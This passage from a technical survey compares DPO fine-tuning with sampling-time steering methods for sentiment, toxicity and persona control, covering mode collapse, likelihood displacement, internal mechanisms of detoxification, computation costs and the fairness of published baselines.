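| Contrastive twists | 0.55 / 0.47 | 1.11 / 1.07 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
| FUDGE twists | 1.01 / 0.77 | 3.24 / 2.00 | 60.93 / 19.85 |
| Distributional policy gradient | 0.72 / 0.57 | 1.09 / 1.12 | 13.27 / 4.90 |
| PPO | 1.04 / 0.87 | 0.98 / 1.32 | 19.37 / 14.07 |

On one-star reviews, contrastive twists came closest to the target in both directions. These figures are for single texts. Full sequential Monte Carlo, which also clones and drops texts, could have brought the output closer. PPO was furthest from the target, but its results varied widely (±0.31 on the first figure). It showed no particular sign of mode-dropping here, since its second figure was lower than its first.

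The results for toxic stories fit the expected pattern better. PPO had the lowest KL(π ‖ π*) of the four methods, but its KL(π* ‖ π) was higher than those of contrastive twists and distributional policy gradient. It rarely wrote stories that were unlikely under the target distribution, but it missed more of the likely ones than those two methods did.

Fine-tuning with distributional policy gradient did best on the infilling test. Exact samples from the target were easy to get, because the frozen model could generate 25 tokens, the last 10 of which served as the given passage. Distributional policy gradient learns directly from such samples. Contrastive twists also use them, but need a second set, drawn from the distribution implied by the current twist function, and Zhao and colleagues could only draw those approximately. Changing the weights therefore does not by itself cause mode-dropping,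 which also depends on the training objective and the available samples.

Zhao and colleagues did not test DPO, and PPO's figures are a poor substitute for DPO's. DPO and PPO have the same target in theory, but DPO learns to rank fixed pairs and does not directly minimise either KL divergence. The toxicity experiment by Kim, Nam and Lee is closer to a direct test. Their combination of sequential Monte Carlo and fine-tuning matched the target's variety better than DPO did.

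### When the target itself is narrow

Even exact sampling produces repetitive text if the target distribution is narrow. In the running example at β = 0.1, "a delight" has 98% of the probability, so nearly all exact samples would be the same. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that common settings, such as a weak drift penalty, tend to produce a concentrated target whichever direction of KL divergence the penalty uses.

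Equal rewards can have a similar effect. If "long" and "a delight" both earned a reward of 1, "long" would still be six times as likely under the target at every value of β, because it is six times as likely under the reference model. Accurate sampling would reproduce that ratio.

Small values of β also exaggerate mild preferences. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) notes that people usually run RLHF and DPO with β between 0.01 and 0.1, and shows that this greatly over-represents the majority's preferences. If 60% of readers prefer a warm review to a dry one, the reward gap under the Bradley–Terry model is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the reference model writes both equally often, the target distribution at β = 0.1 favours the warm review by 58 to 1. A sampling method with the same reward and β would be just as one-sided, so raising β is the first thing to try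 when either approach gives too little variety.

### When DPO makes preferred texts less likely

DPO can reduce the probability of both texts in a pair. Its loss depends on how much the preferred text gains relative to the rejected one, so it still falls when both become less likely, provided the rejected text's probability drops by a larger factor. For example, the earlier policy that gave "watchable" a probability of 0.9 lowered the probability of "a delight" from 0.1 to 0.055.

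Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They describe it as benign when the probability moves to texts about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when it moves to much worse ones. To study it in the simplest setting, they trained models to say in one word whether they agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt.

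| Model | Training pair | Probability of the preferred word | Some words that became more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" and other spellings of it |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |

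Each figure is the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs. Words with the opposite meaning gained probability most often when the two words in the pair were similar. The model decides how likely a word is by comparing the word's vector with its hidden state, and DPO moves the hidden state along the difference between the two words' vectors. The vectors for "No" and "Never" have much in common, so the shared part cancels and what remains can point toward "Yes".

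For longer texts, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with a score based on the model's hidden states:

CHES = h_w · h_l − h_w · h_w

Here h_w and h_l are the sums of the hidden states along the preferred and rejected texts, and the dots are inner products. Training on a pair with a high score is likely to reduce the probability of the preferred text.

The effect can undo safety training. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this and worked better than adding a supervised term that directly raises the probability of preferred texts.

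Sentiment data may be vulnerable to displacement too, since many pairs are two positive continuations of the same opening. ODPO gives such near-ties little weight, which might be another reason it outperformed DPO. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that displacement also affects preferred texts outside the training data.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports an argument that the drop is inevitable. The average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over texts from the reference model is minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. The argument applies if the preferred texts are typical of the reference model, as they roughly are when that model has been fine-tuned on them, but not to IMDb pairs, where the preferred text is the better of two samples.

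Displacement can also reduce variety, through what the same work calls the squeezing effect. Lowering the probability of a rejected text moves probability toward whatever was already most likely. In a simple case, a model has a separate adjustable score for each possible next token and gives "long" a probability of 0.5, "watchable" 0.3 and "surprisingly" 0.2. A training step that pushes down "surprisingly" raises the score of every other token in proportion to its probability. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are 0.62, 0.31 and 0.07, so nearly all the lost probability has gone to "long".

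*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds this effect in theory and experiments, and links it to models that start repeating themselves. DPO partly offsets the effect by also raising the probability of the preferred text, but the effect is still a plausible cause of the lower entropy in the detoxification test.

### What DPO changes inside the model

Lee and colleagues examined how DPO reduces toxicity in GPT-2 Medium. Each neuron they studied adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, scaled by how active the neuron is. Some of these vectors make toxic words more likely. DPO reduced the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but left these vectors almost unchanged. Small changes elsewhere in the model shifted its internal state so that the neurons that add the toxic vectors became less active.

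DPO bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it. Lee and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying the weights that trigger seven of the toxic neurons by ten, which made those neurons easier to activate. Toxicity returned to 0.458.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that DPO reduces toxicity mostly through small shifts across all the neurons they studied. When they set the 256 neurons most associated with toxicity in four pre-DPO models to their post-DPO activity levels, this reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction. Among the neurons that contributed to the reduction, those whose vectors point toward toxicity became less active, and those whose vectors point away from it became more active. About half of all neurons shifted the other way, which increased toxicity, so the overall reduction was the difference between two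 large opposing effects.

Copying the shifts of all the helpful neurons reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma. Yang and colleagues then imitated DPO without training by adjusting each neuron's activity according to the direction of its vector. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, so a higher value means the model has become worse at predicting normal writing. The table shows their results for the mildest of three editing strengths, with log perplexity converted to perplexity.

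| Model | Toxicity: unsteered | Toxicity: DPO | Toxicity: edited activity | Perplexity: unsteered | Perplexity: DPO | Perplexity: edited activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.203 | 21.8 | 23.3 | 21.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.241 | 7.0 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.216 | 100 | 172 | 96 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.125 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 5.9 |

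DPO barely affected GPT-2's perplexity but doubled Llama's, which appears on a logarithmic scale as a rise from 1.94 to 2.69. Editing the neurons' activity reduced toxicity by the same amount with almost no increase in perplexity, so a model can be detoxified without becoming that much worse at predicting normal text. But editing made Llama's continuations of Wikipedia sentences share fewer words with the real ones. This overlap fell from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO.

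Neither study measured variety. Yang and colleagues used greedy decoding, which gives one continuation per prompt, so their results cannot show which of these internal changes makes DPO's output more uniform.

### Losses that preserve variety

Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, add a direct control over variety. The drift penalty in the shared objective consists of two parts:

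KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −H(π) + H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, and H(π, π_ref) is the average of −log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's texts. Their method, H-DPO, multiplies the entropy by a new constant, α. Values above 1 reward variety more than DPO does, and values below 1 reward it less. The same derivation as for DPO gives the loss

L = −log σ(αβ log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_θ(y_l|x)) − β log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

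The only change from DPO is that αβ replaces β in front of the policy's log-ratio. The new optimum is the ordinary target raised to the power 1/α and normalised. In the running example at β = 0.1, setting α to 1.2 raises the target probability of "watchable" from 2% to 4% and the entropy from 0.10 to 0.17 nats. Raising α flattens the distribution over all texts, so it also makes nonsense slightly more likely.

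Omura and colleagues tested H-DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained for chat. Raising α from 1 to 1.2 increased entropy from 1.323 to 1.718 and distinct 2-grams from 0.633 to 0.690. Lowering α to 0.8 reduced entropy to 0.977 and distinct 2-grams to 0.574.

However, Omura and colleagues mainly recommend values of α slightly below 1, because their priority is accuracy. At α = 0.9, the score on school mathematics problems rose from 26.4% to 28.8%, though results varied by about two points between training runs. Models trained with a lower α also tolerated higher sampling temperatures better. On a multiple-choice test, they gave more varied output than DPO at the same accuracy once the temperature was raised. Raising the temperature can therefore sometimes restore variety that is missing at the standard setting, so a fair comparison of variety should adjust the temperature for each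 method. Higher values of α helped on programming problems when the model had more than 100 attempts, since different attempts are then more useful than similar ones.

Other remedies change what the model learns from the preference data. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* describes DivPO, which favours diverse texts among the preferred ones, and versions of DPO that accept ties. Ties would suit sentiment data. If the classifier scores two reviews 0.98 and 0.97, ordinary DPO still trains the model to make one more likely than the other, while a tie would let it keep both likely.

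A third option is to make the training objective mode-covering. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) introduces DMPO, which draws a group of answers to each prompt, builds a target distribution over the group from their rewards, and trains the policy to cover the whole distribution. Compared with GRPO, DMPO improved results by 3.8% to 4.7% on optimisation problems and by 2.0% on mathematics. GRPO's answers also shrank to fewer than 200 tokens, while DMPO's stayed at about 400. The same method could work with a sentiment classifier, which can score every review in a group, but it would lose DPO's advantage of training on a fixed set of texts.

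## What training and sampling cost in computation

A model tuned with DPO writes at its normal speed, while best-of-N does N times the work for every reply. Weng and colleagues stress a different expense, which is that fine-tuning needs another training run for every new attribute. Four costs matter in all, and each method is cheap on some of them and expensive on others:

| Method | Preparing data | Training for each attribute | Generating each token | Changing the attribute or strength later |
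|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Sample and label pairs | Whole model | Same as the plain model | New training run for either |
| Best-of-N | None | None | N times the work | Swap the classifier or change N |
| FUDGE and controlled decoding | Score sampled or existing texts | Prefix scorer | One scorer run per step | Strength is free; a new attribute needs a new scorer |
| GeDi and DExperts | Collect texts with and without the attribute | One or two guide models | Two guide runs | Strength is free; a new attribute needs new guides |
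| TRACE | Sample millions of texts once; score some texts per attribute | One weight per word | About 10% more time | Strength is free; a new attribute takes seconds |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Sample texts close to the target | Twist function | K texts in parallel, plus the twist function | A new β or attribute needs a new twist function |
| MuCoLa | Label texts for a classifier | Classifier | Up to 250 revisions of the whole text | Move the threshold or train another classifier |

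The table assumes a classifier for finished texts already exists. MuCoLa often can't use an existing one, because its classifier must take the language model's embeddings as input. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained a RoBERTa classifier on GPT-2 Large's embeddings.

### Published timings

Weng and colleagues collected training and generation times for several methods:

| Method | Training for each attribute | Generation time relative to the plain model |
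|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 10 seconds | 1.1 |
| GeDi | 5 hours | 2–3 |
| DExperts | 3 minutes to 16 hours | 2–3 |
| Domain fine-tuning | 16 hours | – |
| Prompting with examples | – | About 3 |
| Mix and Match | 2 hours | 7.5 |
| MuCoLa | – | 15–20 |
| PPLM | – | 40 |

Domain fine-tuning is ordinary training on texts that have the attribute. PPLM uses a classifier's gradients to adjust the model's internal state before each token, and Mix and Match revises a finished text one word at a time. Neither column includes DPO, so the table can't show how it compares with TRACE.

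TRACE's 10 seconds also excludes the one-time work of fitting its hidden Markov model. For GPT-2 Large, this took about 18 hours of sampling and 2 hours of training on one GPU. Going by these times, TRACE needs about as much computing time as GeDi for four attributes, and less for five or more.

The figures come from different papers and different hardware, and some don't match the sources cited for them. The clearest case is the ratio of 40 for PPLM, which Weng and colleagues credit to *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021). In that paper's tests on a single GPU, the plain model took 0.094 seconds to write up to 20 tokens and PPLM took 25.39 seconds, 270 times as long. The times in *GeDi* (2020) imply a ratio of 52.

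The table's ratios of 40 and 7.5 may come from *Mix and Match* (2022), which reports 16 seconds for PPLM, 0.4 for FUDGE, and, for its own method, 3 to revise a text and 8 to write a new one. Dividing 16 and 3 by 0.4 gives exactly 40 and 7.5, so both ratios may be relative to FUDGE rather than to the plain model. PPLM is very slow by any of these figures, but the table is too rough to rank methods with similar times.

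DExperts trains one guide on texts with the attribute and another on texts without it. Like emulated fine-tuning, it then multiplies the frozen model's token probabilities by the ratio of the guides' probabilities, raised to a power. Training time depends mostly on the amount of data. With guides the size of GPT-2 Large, Liu and colleagues needed about 6 minutes for sentiment, using fewer than 10,000 film reviews, and 16 hours for toxicity, using 1.6 million comments. They also reduced toxicity substantially with about 650 toxic comments and 3 minutes of training.

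How much a guide slows generation depends on its size relative to the model it steers. GeDi's guide, which has 345 million parameters, made GPT-2 Large about 2.9 times slower in Liu and colleagues' test, but made GPT-2 XL, which is twice as large, only 1.6 times slower in *GeDi*'s own test. A small guide should therefore slow today's much larger models less.

### When DPO training pays for itself

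DPO costs more at the start and less for each text, so it becomes cheaper than a slower method after enough use. The original IMDb experiment gives a rough idea of how much use that takes. Rafailov and colleagues sampled 100,000 completions and made 150,000 pairs from them. The estimate below adds three assumptions:

- Each completion has 60 tokens.
- Training goes through the pairs once.
- A backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, costs as much as two forward passes.

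The unit of computation is one forward pass of the model over one token. Sampling 100,000 completions of 60 tokens each takes 6 million passes. The pairs contain 300,000 texts, counting repeats, or 18 million tokens. Each token needs one forward pass through the reference model, one through the policy, and a backward pass equivalent to two forward passes, so training takes the equivalent of 72 million passes. Sampling and training together take 78 million.

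Best-of-16 uses 15 extra passes for every token it returns. This extra computation equals that of DPO training after 78 million / 15 = 5.2 million output tokens, or about 87,000 completions. A method that adds only 10% to the computation for each token reaches the same amount after 780 million tokens, or 13 million completions. A busy service could generate that much text quickly, but a research project might never do so.

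Changing how the training is done moves both figures:

| DPO training | Passes before use | Output tokens to repay against best-of-16 | Output tokens to repay against 10% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 78 million | 5.2 million | 780 million |
| Four values of β | 294 million | 19.6 million | 2.9 billion |
| One run with LoRA | 60 million | 4.0 million | 600 million |
| One run, each completion processed once | 30 million | 2.0 million | 300 million |

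The second row covers four runs, one for each value of β in the original sweep, all using the same samples. LoRA trains only small add-on weights. Its backward pass still goes through the whole model but skips most of the computation of weight changes, so the estimate counts it as one forward pass instead of two. LoRA therefore cuts computation by a smaller fraction than it cuts the number of trained weights. The last row relies on every completion appearing in three pairs. Rafailov and colleagues' published code can calculate a completion's probability once and use it in all three if they are in the same batch.

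Training a prefix scorer for the sampling method also takes computation. Suppose the scorer is as large as the language model and learns from the same 100,000 completions. Sampling the completions and training the scorer would take 24 million passes, 54 million fewer than DPO. Running the scorer would double the computation for each generated token, so DPO would make up the difference after 54 million tokens.

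DPO can take less computation than TRACE. TRACE trains its hidden Markov model on 10 million sampled texts. If these also averaged 60 tokens, sampling them took 600 million passes, nearly eight times the computation of one DPO run. For a single attribute, DPO would then have the advantage from the first token. TRACE would gain the advantage at around the eighth attribute, or the third if each DPO model needed a sweep over four values of β.

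The strength of steering matters even more for best-of-N. Best-of-4 would use more computation than DPO only after 26 million output tokens. Matching the DPO review model that drifted 6.76 nats takes at least 2,300 samples per review, so best-of-N would use as much computation as DPO's entire training in fewer than 600 reviews. Blockwise control could delay that point, since it can match best-of-N with far fewer samples.

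These estimates leave out the classifier. RoBERTa-large has a bit under half as many parameters as GPT-2-large, and best-of-16 must run it on all 16 candidates. Counting the classifier for both methods lowers the first break-even point from 5.2 million tokens to about 3.6 million. The estimates also don't measure quality, so they are useful only when both methods would produce acceptable text.

### Latency and memory

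The amount of computation doesn't reliably predict how long a user waits. MuCoLa's 250 revisions require the equivalent of up to 500 forward passes per token, if a backward pass that doesn't update the weights counts as one. Yet Kumar and colleagues report a running time only 15 to 20 times that of ordinary generation, because each revision processes all positions in parallel. Small guides, by contrast, can add more time than their size suggests. Two 124-million-parameter guides together have about a third as many parameters as GPT-2 Large, but they doubled its generation time in Liu and colleagues' test.

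Best-of-N also benefits from parallel processing, because all its candidates can be generated at once, whereas methods that learn from one batch of samples before drawing the next must run their batches in sequence. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, compared best-of-256 with two such methods on an H200 GPU. Both add vectors to the model's hidden states just before it chooses each token, and adjust those vectors over 16 rounds of 16 samples. AISP tries random changes to the vectors and favours those that earn more reward, while MISVO, the newer method, estimates which direction raises the reward and penalises drift.

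| Model | Method | Seconds per prompt | Peak memory | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | Best-of-256 | 24.4 | 3.7 GB | 8.70 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | AISP | 43.3 | 3.5 GB | 9.09 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | MISVO | 49.3 | 10.7 GB | 9.29 |
| Gemma3-4B | Best-of-256 | 79.1 | 12.2 GB | 9.10 |
| Gemma3-4B | AISP | 195.7 | 10.5 GB | 9.27 |
| Gemma3-4B | MISVO | 167.1 | 38.8 GB | 9.56 |

The reward here is a general preference score rather than sentiment. MISVO reached the highest reward for the same number of samples, but it took twice as long as best-of-256 and used about three times the memory. Best-of-N could have drawn roughly 500 samples in that time, which would have narrowed the reward gap by an unknown amount. The timings cover only ten prompts per model, processed one at a time.

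TRACE's 10% overhead is also for generating one text at a time. With 4,096 hidden states and GPT-2's vocabulary, its hidden Markov model has over 200 million parameters, more than a quarter as many as GPT-2 Large. The overhead could be higher on a server that handles many requests together, which has less idle capacity for the extra work.

For DPO, memory is mainly a problem during training, when the GPU must hold the policy, its gradients and usually the reference model. Afterwards, the tuned model takes no more memory than the original. MuCoLa saves memory by revising each token's embedding, which has 1,280 numbers in GPT-2 Large, instead of a score for each of about 50,000 vocabulary items. Kumar and colleagues could revise texts of up to 500 tokens this way, whereas the version with vocabulary scores ran out of memory beyond 20. However, MuCoLa requires the text's length in advance.

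### Access to the model

Best-of-N works with any model that returns text. FUDGE, GeDi, DExperts and TRACE also need the probabilities of possible next tokens, which commercial services may hide or restrict. A partial list of these probabilities can be enough. Liu and colleagues used DExperts to steer GPT-3 Ada through a service that showed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 25 fell from 51.5% to 11.1%, about the same level as with DExperts on GPT-2.

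MuCoLa needs gradients from both the language model and the classifier. MISVO needs the hidden states and output layer, but its reward can come from a closed system that returns only a score. DPO training requires access to the weights, but anyone can then use the tuned model without a classifier.

### Changing and combining attributes

Entesari and colleagues argue for steering during generation when the reward depends on the user or changes over time. The break-even estimate supports this, because DPO needs another training run for each new attribute or value of β. If only β changes, an engineer can avoid retraining by running the tuned and reference models together and raising the ratio of their token probabilities to a chosen power, but this roughly doubles the computation needed for generation and only approximates the new target.

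Adjusting a method that guides a frozen model usually requires changing only one number. In TRACE, that number sharpens the look-ahead, which raises perplexity. By contrast, in a test of MuCoLa on 100 prompts, lowering the permitted toxicity probability from 0.5 to 0.01 reduced toxicity and left perplexity about the same, although stricter constraints reduced variety in the sentiment tests.

The difference in training computation is clearest in personalisation. Weng and colleagues fitted TRACE to 76 fictional and historical characters, using about 300 question-and-answer pairs and three seconds of training for each. All 76 took about four minutes, after the 20 hours of one-time work. Full fine-tuning would produce 76 copies of GPT-2 Large, nearly 120 GB at two bytes per weight, while TRACE stores one number per vocabulary item for each character. LoRA would also avoid most of that storage,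 but it would still need 76 training runs. The evidence on quality is weaker than on speed, because the classifier used to steer each character also scored the results.

Some guides can handle attributes or kinds of text that they did not see in training. *GeDi* trained a guide on four news topics and found it could steer GPT-2 toward others, such as space or history, given only the topic's name. This worked well for short, neutral prompts but less well for longer ones. In another test, a guide trained on film reviews controlled the tone of book passages. Human raters thought 2% to 16% of the guided passages resembled film reviews, depending on the guide and the tone, compared with 55% to 65% when the guide wrote the text itself. Reusing a guide for a new kind of text can therefore avoid a training run that a fine-tuned model might need.

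Combining attributes takes little extra computation in TRACE, which multiplies the word weights for each attribute and runs the same calculation once. On GPT-2 Large, combining the non-toxic and political classifiers raised the average political score from 0.169 to 0.344. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation was 2.7%, almost the same as with the non-toxic classifier alone. Multiplying the weights assumes that the two attributes are independent once the text is known. GeDi and DExperts can combine guides in a similar way, but each added guide slows generation.

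DPO can learn a combination of two attributes in one run if the pairs reflect both, but each combination needs its own run. Five attributes that users can switch on and off give 31 combinations, which would take about 2.4 billion passes at 78 million each. Mixing five separate DPO models during generation needs only five training runs, but five model passes for every token.

Requesting a combination of attributes doesn't guarantee a usable text. Kumar and colleagues asked MuCoLa for positive continuations that contained a word usually associated with negative sentiment, and for the reverse. MuCoLa failed about 90% of the time, which they think is because the two requirements are incompatible for most prompts.

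## Whether the comparisons are fair and hold for larger models

A sweep over four values of β takes nearly four times the computation of a single DPO run, so researchers testing a new sampling method have a reason to train only one DPO model. Beating that model is evidence against DPO only if the model was close to the best DPO can do.

### What a DPO baseline needs

A fair DPO baseline needs enough preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues used 150,000 for positive sentiment. In Amini and colleagues' toxicity test, DPO trained on 8,000 or 9,000 pairs barely improved on the unsteered model. The pairs should also come from the model being tuned, since DPO learns little about kinds of text missing from its data.

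The experimenters should also try several values of β and test the model at several stages of training. Otherwise, they would be comparing a single point on the reward–KL frontier from DPO with a whole curve from a sampling method whose strength can be adjusted. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, used β = 0.1 by default but 0.5 for summaries.

The grader should be different from the classifier that labelled the training data, so that the test can reveal over-optimisation. The comparison is also unfair if only one of the methods learned from the grader.

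Here is how four of the main comparisons measure up:

| Comparison | Number of pairs | Source of the pairs | β and stopping point | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original IMDb test | 150,000 | The model being tuned | Four values of β, tested every 100 steps | The classifier that labelled the pairs |
| Controlled decoding | New pairs throughout training | The model being tuned | Several strengths | The exact reward for length, a separate language model for the other tests |
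| TRACE | Not stated | Greedy text and deliberately toxic text | Not stated | Perspective, which also labelled TRACE's training data |
| W2S-AlignTree | Not stated | A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 | β = 0.1 only | The classifier that labelled the pairs |

The IMDb test meets every condition except having a separate grader, but it did not include sampling. Controlled decoding comes closest to meeting all four conditions, so its results in favour of sampling deserve more weight than those of the other two, although it did not test sentiment.

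### How TRACE's DPO baseline was trained

Weng and colleagues adapted the DPO code of Lee and colleagues to GPT-2 Large and Gemma-2B, but their appendix does not give β or the number of pairs, or describe any tuning. Lee and colleagues made 24,576 pairs using Wikipedia sentences as prompts. They trained with β = 0.1 and stopped when the loss on held-out pairs no longer improved, after about 6,000 pairs. They generated the toxic texts by steering GPT-2 with a simple classifier they had trained on online comments.

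If Weng and colleagues kept this recipe, TRACE had an advantage because its training matched the final test more closely than DPO's did. TRACE's classifier learned from GPT-2's continuations of RealToxicityPrompts openings, scored by Perspective. The test used other openings from the same collection and was also scored by Perspective. DPO learned from continuations of Wikipedia sentences and a different definition of toxicity. The two methods still reduced toxicity about equally on GPT-2 Large, so DPO's result there is better than it looks. TRACE's lead on Gemma-2B could come partly from its closer match to the test.

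In the detoxification comparison, Weng and colleagues ran only the unsteered model, DPO and TRACE themselves. They took the figures for DExperts, GeDi, PPLM and domain fine-tuning from a 2021 paper, and those for MuCoLa, FUDGE, PPO and Quark from two 2022 papers.

The copied figures do not fit well with the new ones. PPLM, which is meant to reduce toxicity, has an average highest toxicity of 0.520, while the unsteered GPT-2 has 0.385. A change in Perspective or another part of the test between 2021 and 2025 is a more likely explanation than PPLM making the model much more toxic. TRACE's small lead over Quark (0.187 against 0.196) is therefore unreliable. The comparison with DPO avoids this problem because both results are new.

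### W2S-AlignTree's baseline

Ding and colleagues trained the DPO models with a standard software package's default procedure and a single β, but tried three settings for their own method. They describe one set of sentiment pairs, all written by a small GPT-2 model, so the DPO versions of Llama and Qwen appear to have learned from reviews by a much weaker model. Supervised training before DPO probably reduced the mismatch, but these were still poor conditions for DPO.

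DPO nevertheless had the higher sentiment score on four of the five models. DPO might have led by more with better tuning, so the flaws in this comparison strengthen the case for it on raw sentiment. Ding and colleagues did not measure which method is better at equal drift.

### What a fixed dataset cannot teach

The analysis by Kim and colleagues shows why the source of the pairs matters. They calculate how one small training step changes the implicit reward of a response y:

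change in r̂(x,y) ≈ 2α × [P_true(y) − P_model(y)] × p(x,y) × (∂r̂/∂θ)²

Here α is the step size, P_true is the response's actual chance of winning a comparison, and P_model is that chance as calculated from the current model's implicit rewards. The term p(x,y) is how often the prompt and response appear together in the data, and the last factor measures how strongly the response's implicit reward depends on the weights.

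The more the model underestimates a response, and the more often that response appears, the larger the update. If the response never appears, p(x,y) is zero and the training step leaves the model's estimate of it unchanged. DPO therefore can't learn from an excellent review that the model could write but that no pair contains. Kim and colleagues describe this part of the problem as a flat plateau, where the loss gives no direction for improvement.

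Adding excellent texts from another source may not help either. Kim and colleagues show that if the reference model gives a text zero probability, the optimal DPO policy does too, even when the text is in the data. Real models rarely give a text exactly zero probability, but very small probabilities cause a similar problem. Suppose DPO raises a preferred text's probability from one in a billion to one in ten million and leaves the rejected text's probability unchanged. At β = 1, the implicit reward gap is log 100 = 4.6, so the model assigns the preference a probability of 99%. The loss on that pair is then almost zero, even though the model will practically never write the preferred text.

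These results treat each response separately, whereas a language model uses the same weights for all of them. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of sharing weights by training on a single pair. The preferred response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. The probability of an unrelated response hardly changed, but a response similar in meaning to the preferred one became noticeably more likely. This transfer may explain how Llama could learn positive sentiment from GPT-2's reviews. It can also do harm by contributing to likelihood displacement, which Kim and colleagues saw when they trained on many pairs at once.

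### What online data adds

In Kim and colleagues' version of online DPO, each round has three steps:

1. Train the model with DPO on the current pairs.
2. Make the trained model the new reference model.
3. Use it to generate new pairs for the next round.

In the running example, the original model writes "a delight" with probability 0.1, so a set of four samples includes it 34% of the time. If the first round reaches the target distribution at β = 0.5, the probability of "a delight" rises to 0.34, and a new set of four includes it 81% of the time. The second round therefore has far more comparisons involving the best text. Kim and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that frequent high-quality responses strengthen the training signal.

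Replacing the reference model also changes the target. If each round reaches its target, two rounds multiply the original probabilities by exp(r/β) twice, which is the same as halving β. In the example, "a delight" would then have a probability of 0.66, and the drift from the original model would be 1.06 nats instead of 0.30. Measuring drift only from the latest reference would miss most of this change. A fair test of online DPO should therefore measure drift from the original model, or keep that model as the reference throughout.

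### What the larger models were asked to do

Most of the sentiment experiments used GPT-2, which was not trained to follow instructions. Someone using a current chat model can ask for a positive review, which requires only a slightly longer prompt and no preference pairs or classifier.

Ding and colleagues tested chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters but did not instruct them to write positive reviews. Their prompt was "Here is a movie review:", followed by the opening of the review. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.31 without steering and 4.74 with W2S-AlignTree. The gain shows that the search works, but an instruction to write a positive review might have achieved much of it.

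Weng and colleagues compared TRACE with prompting on 76 characters, and TRACE scored higher for most of them. However, the numerical comparison used GPT-2 Large, and the prompt described the role without giving examples. For Gemma-2B, they gave the prompted model ten sample answers but published only example replies, not scores. These results are weak evidence against prompting, particularly because TRACE's own classifiers were used for grading.

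### DPO beside prompting and steering vectors

In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) compared DPO with prompting on four instruction-following models. They steered the models toward emotions, such as joy and anger, and personality traits, such as extraversion. Their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but they found the same general pattern in a 70-billion-parameter Llama and two 4-billion-parameter models.

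They compared four kinds of steering:

- Prompting told the model which emotion to express, sometimes with examples.
- Supervised fine-tuning trained small add-on weights on texts that express the emotion.
- DPO trained the same kind of add-on weights on pairs of texts with and without it.
- Activation steering added a vector to the model's hidden states as it wrote. One way to make the vector is to average the hidden states for emotional texts and subtract the average for other texts.

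The tests came from psychology. The model described its feelings, recalled an imaginary memory and completed ambiguous situations, and GPT-4o identified the emotion in each answer. In another test, the model chose its current emotion from a list. The results below are for emotions on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, with fluency and coherence rated from 1 to 5:

| Method | Written answers with the intended emotion | Correct choice from the list | Fluency | Coherence |
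|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | – | – | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Instruction only | 77.5% | 100% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Instruction with examples | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Vector at two middle layers | 74.5% | 98.6% | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Strong vector at every layer | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| DPO | 57.8% | 34.0% | 4.5 | 3.8 |

Prompting with examples gave the best result among methods that kept the text readable. A strong vector at every layer produced the intended emotion more often but made the text less fluent, which Banayeeanzade and colleagues count as a failure of the method. The multiple-choice test is less informative because a prompt that names the emotion practically gives the model the answer.

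DPO came last on written answers, but its training did not meet the conditions for a fair baseline. Its preference pairs came from texts written by people, not by the model being tuned. The DPO model in the table was trained for 128 steps, while the supervised model was trained for 2,048 steps on a different dataset. With the same type of vector at the same strength, changing the dataset alone raised the success rate from 52.6% to 72.7%, which is more than the gap of about 16 points between supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The study is good evidence that prompting is a strong baseline, but it only weakly supports the claim that DPO is a poor way to teach an emotion.

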